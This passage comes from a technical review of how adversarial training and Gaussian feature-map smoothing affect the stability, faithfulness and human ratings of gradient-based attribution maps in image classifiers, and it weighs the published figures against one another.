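The last term contains the Hessian $\nabla^2 f$, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how fast the gradient changes. If training keeps the Hessian small, the gradient is more stable. The gradient also better predicts the effect of larger input changes, because for a function with no curvature it gives the exact effect of a change of any size.

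However, the right-hand side is only an upper limit, and it can be very high even when a network's adversarial loss is low. For example, the fine ripples described earlier add almost nothing to the adversarial loss but have very high curvature. The theorem therefore makes it plausible, but does not guarantee, that adversarial training smooths the gradient. Chalasani and colleagues' exact equivalence between adversarial training and stable IG covers only one-layer models.

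### Smoothing the feature maps

Bhusal and colleagues try to reduce curvature by blurring a feature map, the grid of numbers that one channel of a convolutional layer produces. Their smoothing block replaces each number with a weighted average over a 3-by-3 neighbourhood, mixes the blurred channels with learned weights, and adds the result to the original map $A$:

$$\mathrm{SmoothBlock}(A) = A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\bigl(\mathcal{G}_\sigma(A)\bigr).$$

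Here $\mathcal{G}_\sigma$ is the Gaussian blur. The unblurred map $A$ also passes through, which helps preserve accuracy but lets sharp detail through. They insert one block after the first stage and train the network against the usual attacks.

The block barely changed sparsity and raised SSIM further, most clearly on ImageNette. Its effect on ROS was mixed. The table includes a variant that takes a plain average of the neighbourhood instead of a Gaussian one:

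| Attribution | Dataset | ROS, natural | ROS, adversarial | With Gaussian blur | With plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 | 12.16 |
| Input gradient | CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 | 2.59 |
| Input gradient | ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 | 2.52 |
| IG | Fashion-MNIST | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 | 10.18 |
| IG | CIFAR-10 | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 | 4.60 |
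| IG | ImageNette | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 | 5.03 |

(For IG on CIFAR-10 with the Gaussian blur, the paper gives 4.36 in its main results and 4.16 in its comparison of filters.)

With the Gaussian blur, ROS was lower than after adversarial training alone in all six cases, but never lower than the natural network's. The claim that smoothing restores stability is therefore too strong. For the input gradient on CIFAR-10, the blur made almost no difference. Placing the block later in the CIFAR-10 network left ROS slightly higher than with no block.

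The last two columns also give a rough idea of how noisy these numbers are. The formula in the paper's supplement bases the Gaussian's width on the image size, which makes it more than four pixels even for the smallest images. A Gaussian that wide is almost flat over a 3-by-3 neighbourhood, with corner weights at least 95% of the central one. The two filters should therefore behave almost identically, yet their ROS values differ by as much as 1.62. On ImageNette, the filters' values differ by more than those of the natural and adversarially trained networks. If the supplement describes the filter correctly, chance differences between training runs could explain the reported loss of output-side stability on ImageNette, though probably not the much larger loss on Fashion-MNIST.

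Smoothing mostly preserved faithfulness. For the input gradient, ROAD scores rose to 0.23 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.24 on CIFAR-10 and 0.19 on ImageNette. The ImageNette score was well above the 0.13 of both other networks, although the Gini index hardly changed. For IG, the score stayed at 0.49 on CIFAR-10 but fell from 0.40 to 0.38 on ImageNette and from 0.31 to 0.28 on Fashion-MNIST, where the natural network scored 0.32.

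### Whether stability costs faithfulness

An attribution method that gave every input the same map would be perfectly stable but explain nothing, so at some point more stability must reduce faithfulness. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, argue that this tradeoff depends on whether the model is already robust. They prove that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model already has robust explanations. For a model that isn't robust, averaging it over nearby inputs also makes the explanations more robust, but can make them less faithful. They prove this second claim for SmoothGrad and support it with experiments on six attribution methods and four network architectures.

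A SmoothGrad map describes an averaged version of the network that nobody uses to make predictions, whereas the input gradient of an adversarially trained network, with or without the smoothing block, is the exact gradient of the network in use. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They describe methods that smooth a map after training as explaining a surrogate model, and they measure the resulting "explanation gap". Regularising the network instead reduces its reliance on fine detail directly. A robust network's explanations need no such averaging, but Bhusal and colleagues' networks lost at least 10 points of accuracy.

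Yeh and colleagues' results seem to contradict Tan and Tian, because smoothing improved stability and faithfulness together. They define infidelity as the average squared error when the attribution $\Phi$ predicts the effect of removing a perturbation $I$ from the input:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\langle I, \Phi\rangle - (f(x) - f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Sensitivity is the most an attribution can change when the input moves by up to a given distance. On a naturally trained MNIST network, SmoothGrad lowered the input gradient's sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. As Yeh and colleagues widened the region they averaged over, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose.

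An example from their paper shows how smoothing can help. A function of two features $a$ and $b$ climbs in steps, so that only one feature has any local effect at each point. At (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0). At (20, 12.1) the output is 16.1 and the gradient is (0, 1). The attribution is as sparse as possible, but it switches entirely from $a$ to $b$ when $b$ changes by 0.2. Averaging the gradient over a wide region gives about (0.5, 0.5) everywhere, which is stable but not sparse. If $b$ rises from 11.9 to 15.9, the output rises by 2, as the averaged gradient predicts, while the gradient at the starting point predicts no change. If $b$ rises by only 0.05, the output doesn't change, as the gradient at the starting point predicts.

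Smoothing can therefore make a map less faithful to small changes and more faithful to large ones. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) finds a trade-off partly because it defines fidelity as closeness to the unsmoothed gradient, which any smoothing reduces. Yeh and colleagues find an improvement because they test large changes to the image. Faithfulness to large changes matters more to a user who wants to know what would happen if part of a picture were missing.

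Yeh and colleagues also compared a natural MNIST network with Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained one, seven years before Bhusal and colleagues' study. Both measures were lower on the robust network for all eight attributions they tried. Four of the eight were:

| Attribution | Sensitivity, natural | Sensitivity, robust | Infidelity, natural | Infidelity, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 2.32 | 0.21 | 2.42 | 0.36 |
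| IG | 2.05 | 0.16 | 1.78 | 0.21 |
| SHAP | 0.35 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 0.14 |
| Their own method | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.06 |

Differences in scale may explain much of this apparent improvement. Infidelity is a squared error in the network's output, so if one network's output responds half as strongly as another's to every change, its infidelity is a quarter as large for an equally good attribution. All eight infidelities fell by a factor of 5 to 9, including that of Yeh and colleagues' own method, which is designed to minimize infidelity on each network. If the robust network's output responded about 2.7 times less strongly, that alone would reduce infidelity sevenfold. Dividing infidelity by the average squared change in output would remove this effect.

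The sensitivities of the first two attributions have a similar problem. The natural network's values are 2.32 and 2.05, but Yeh and colleagues say that they rescaled each map to length 1, and two vectors of length 1 can't be more than 2 apart. Elsewhere they report sensitivities of 0.56 and 0.47 for the same attributions on MNIST. The larger figures probably come from maps that weren't rescaled, in which case the robust network's smaller gradients would by themselves lower its sensitivities. The sensitivity of SHAP doesn't have this problem and improves less, from 0.35 on the natural network to 0.23 on the robust one.

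*Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (2024) questions whether a robust classifier also has robust explanations. It tests explanations against an attacker who pushes the attribution map towards a chosen target while keeping the prediction fixed. Its training method adds a term that makes the distance between the map and the target vary more gently, or more sharply, around each image. Gentler variation made explanations easier to attack and sharper variation made them harder to attack, while the robustness of the predictions barely changed. The paper concludes that defending predictions and defending explanations are separate goals.

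The disagreement with Tan and Tian may come partly from the definition of robustness. The 2024 paper measures how far a map remains from the attacker's target after the attack. If the attacker wants the map to highlight the top-left corner and the highlight moves from a bird to the sky instead, the attack has missed its target, but the map has not been stable. Even so, the experiment shows that how easily an attacker can steer a map can change without changing how easily the same attacker can fool the classifier, so a robust accuracy score can't replace testing the explanations.

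### Human ratings of the maps

Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate input-gradient maps for 20 images, half from Fashion-MNIST and half from CIFAR-10. The students saw a map from each of the three networks without knowing which was which. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it led them to trust the classification. At the end they chose the most comprehensible of three maps side by side:

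| Training | Sufficiency | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Students often called the natural network's maps too noisy, and some said the adversarially trained network's maps were sharp but left out parts of the object. The smoothed network's maps were no sparser, so sparsity was not what the students liked most.

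The ratings measure plausibility, because the students knew what was in each picture but had no information about how the networks worked. They could judge only whether a map looked like a good reason for the label. They trusted the natural network's maps least, although that network was about 10 points more accurate than the others on both datasets.

Yeh and colleagues had run a smaller study with 16 people that came closer to measuring faithfulness. They trained one network to recognise birds and frogs from a picture and another to do so from the caption beside it, and confirmed what each relied on by showing it the picture or the caption alone. Participants then looked at attribution maps and guessed whether the network had used the picture or the caption. They were right 47% of the time with the input gradient, 50% with SmoothGrad and 53% with IG, no better than chance. They were right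 88% of the time with the attribution that minimises infidelity, but it had an advantage because Yeh and colleagues had built it to measure the effect of removing exactly those two parts, the picture and the caption.
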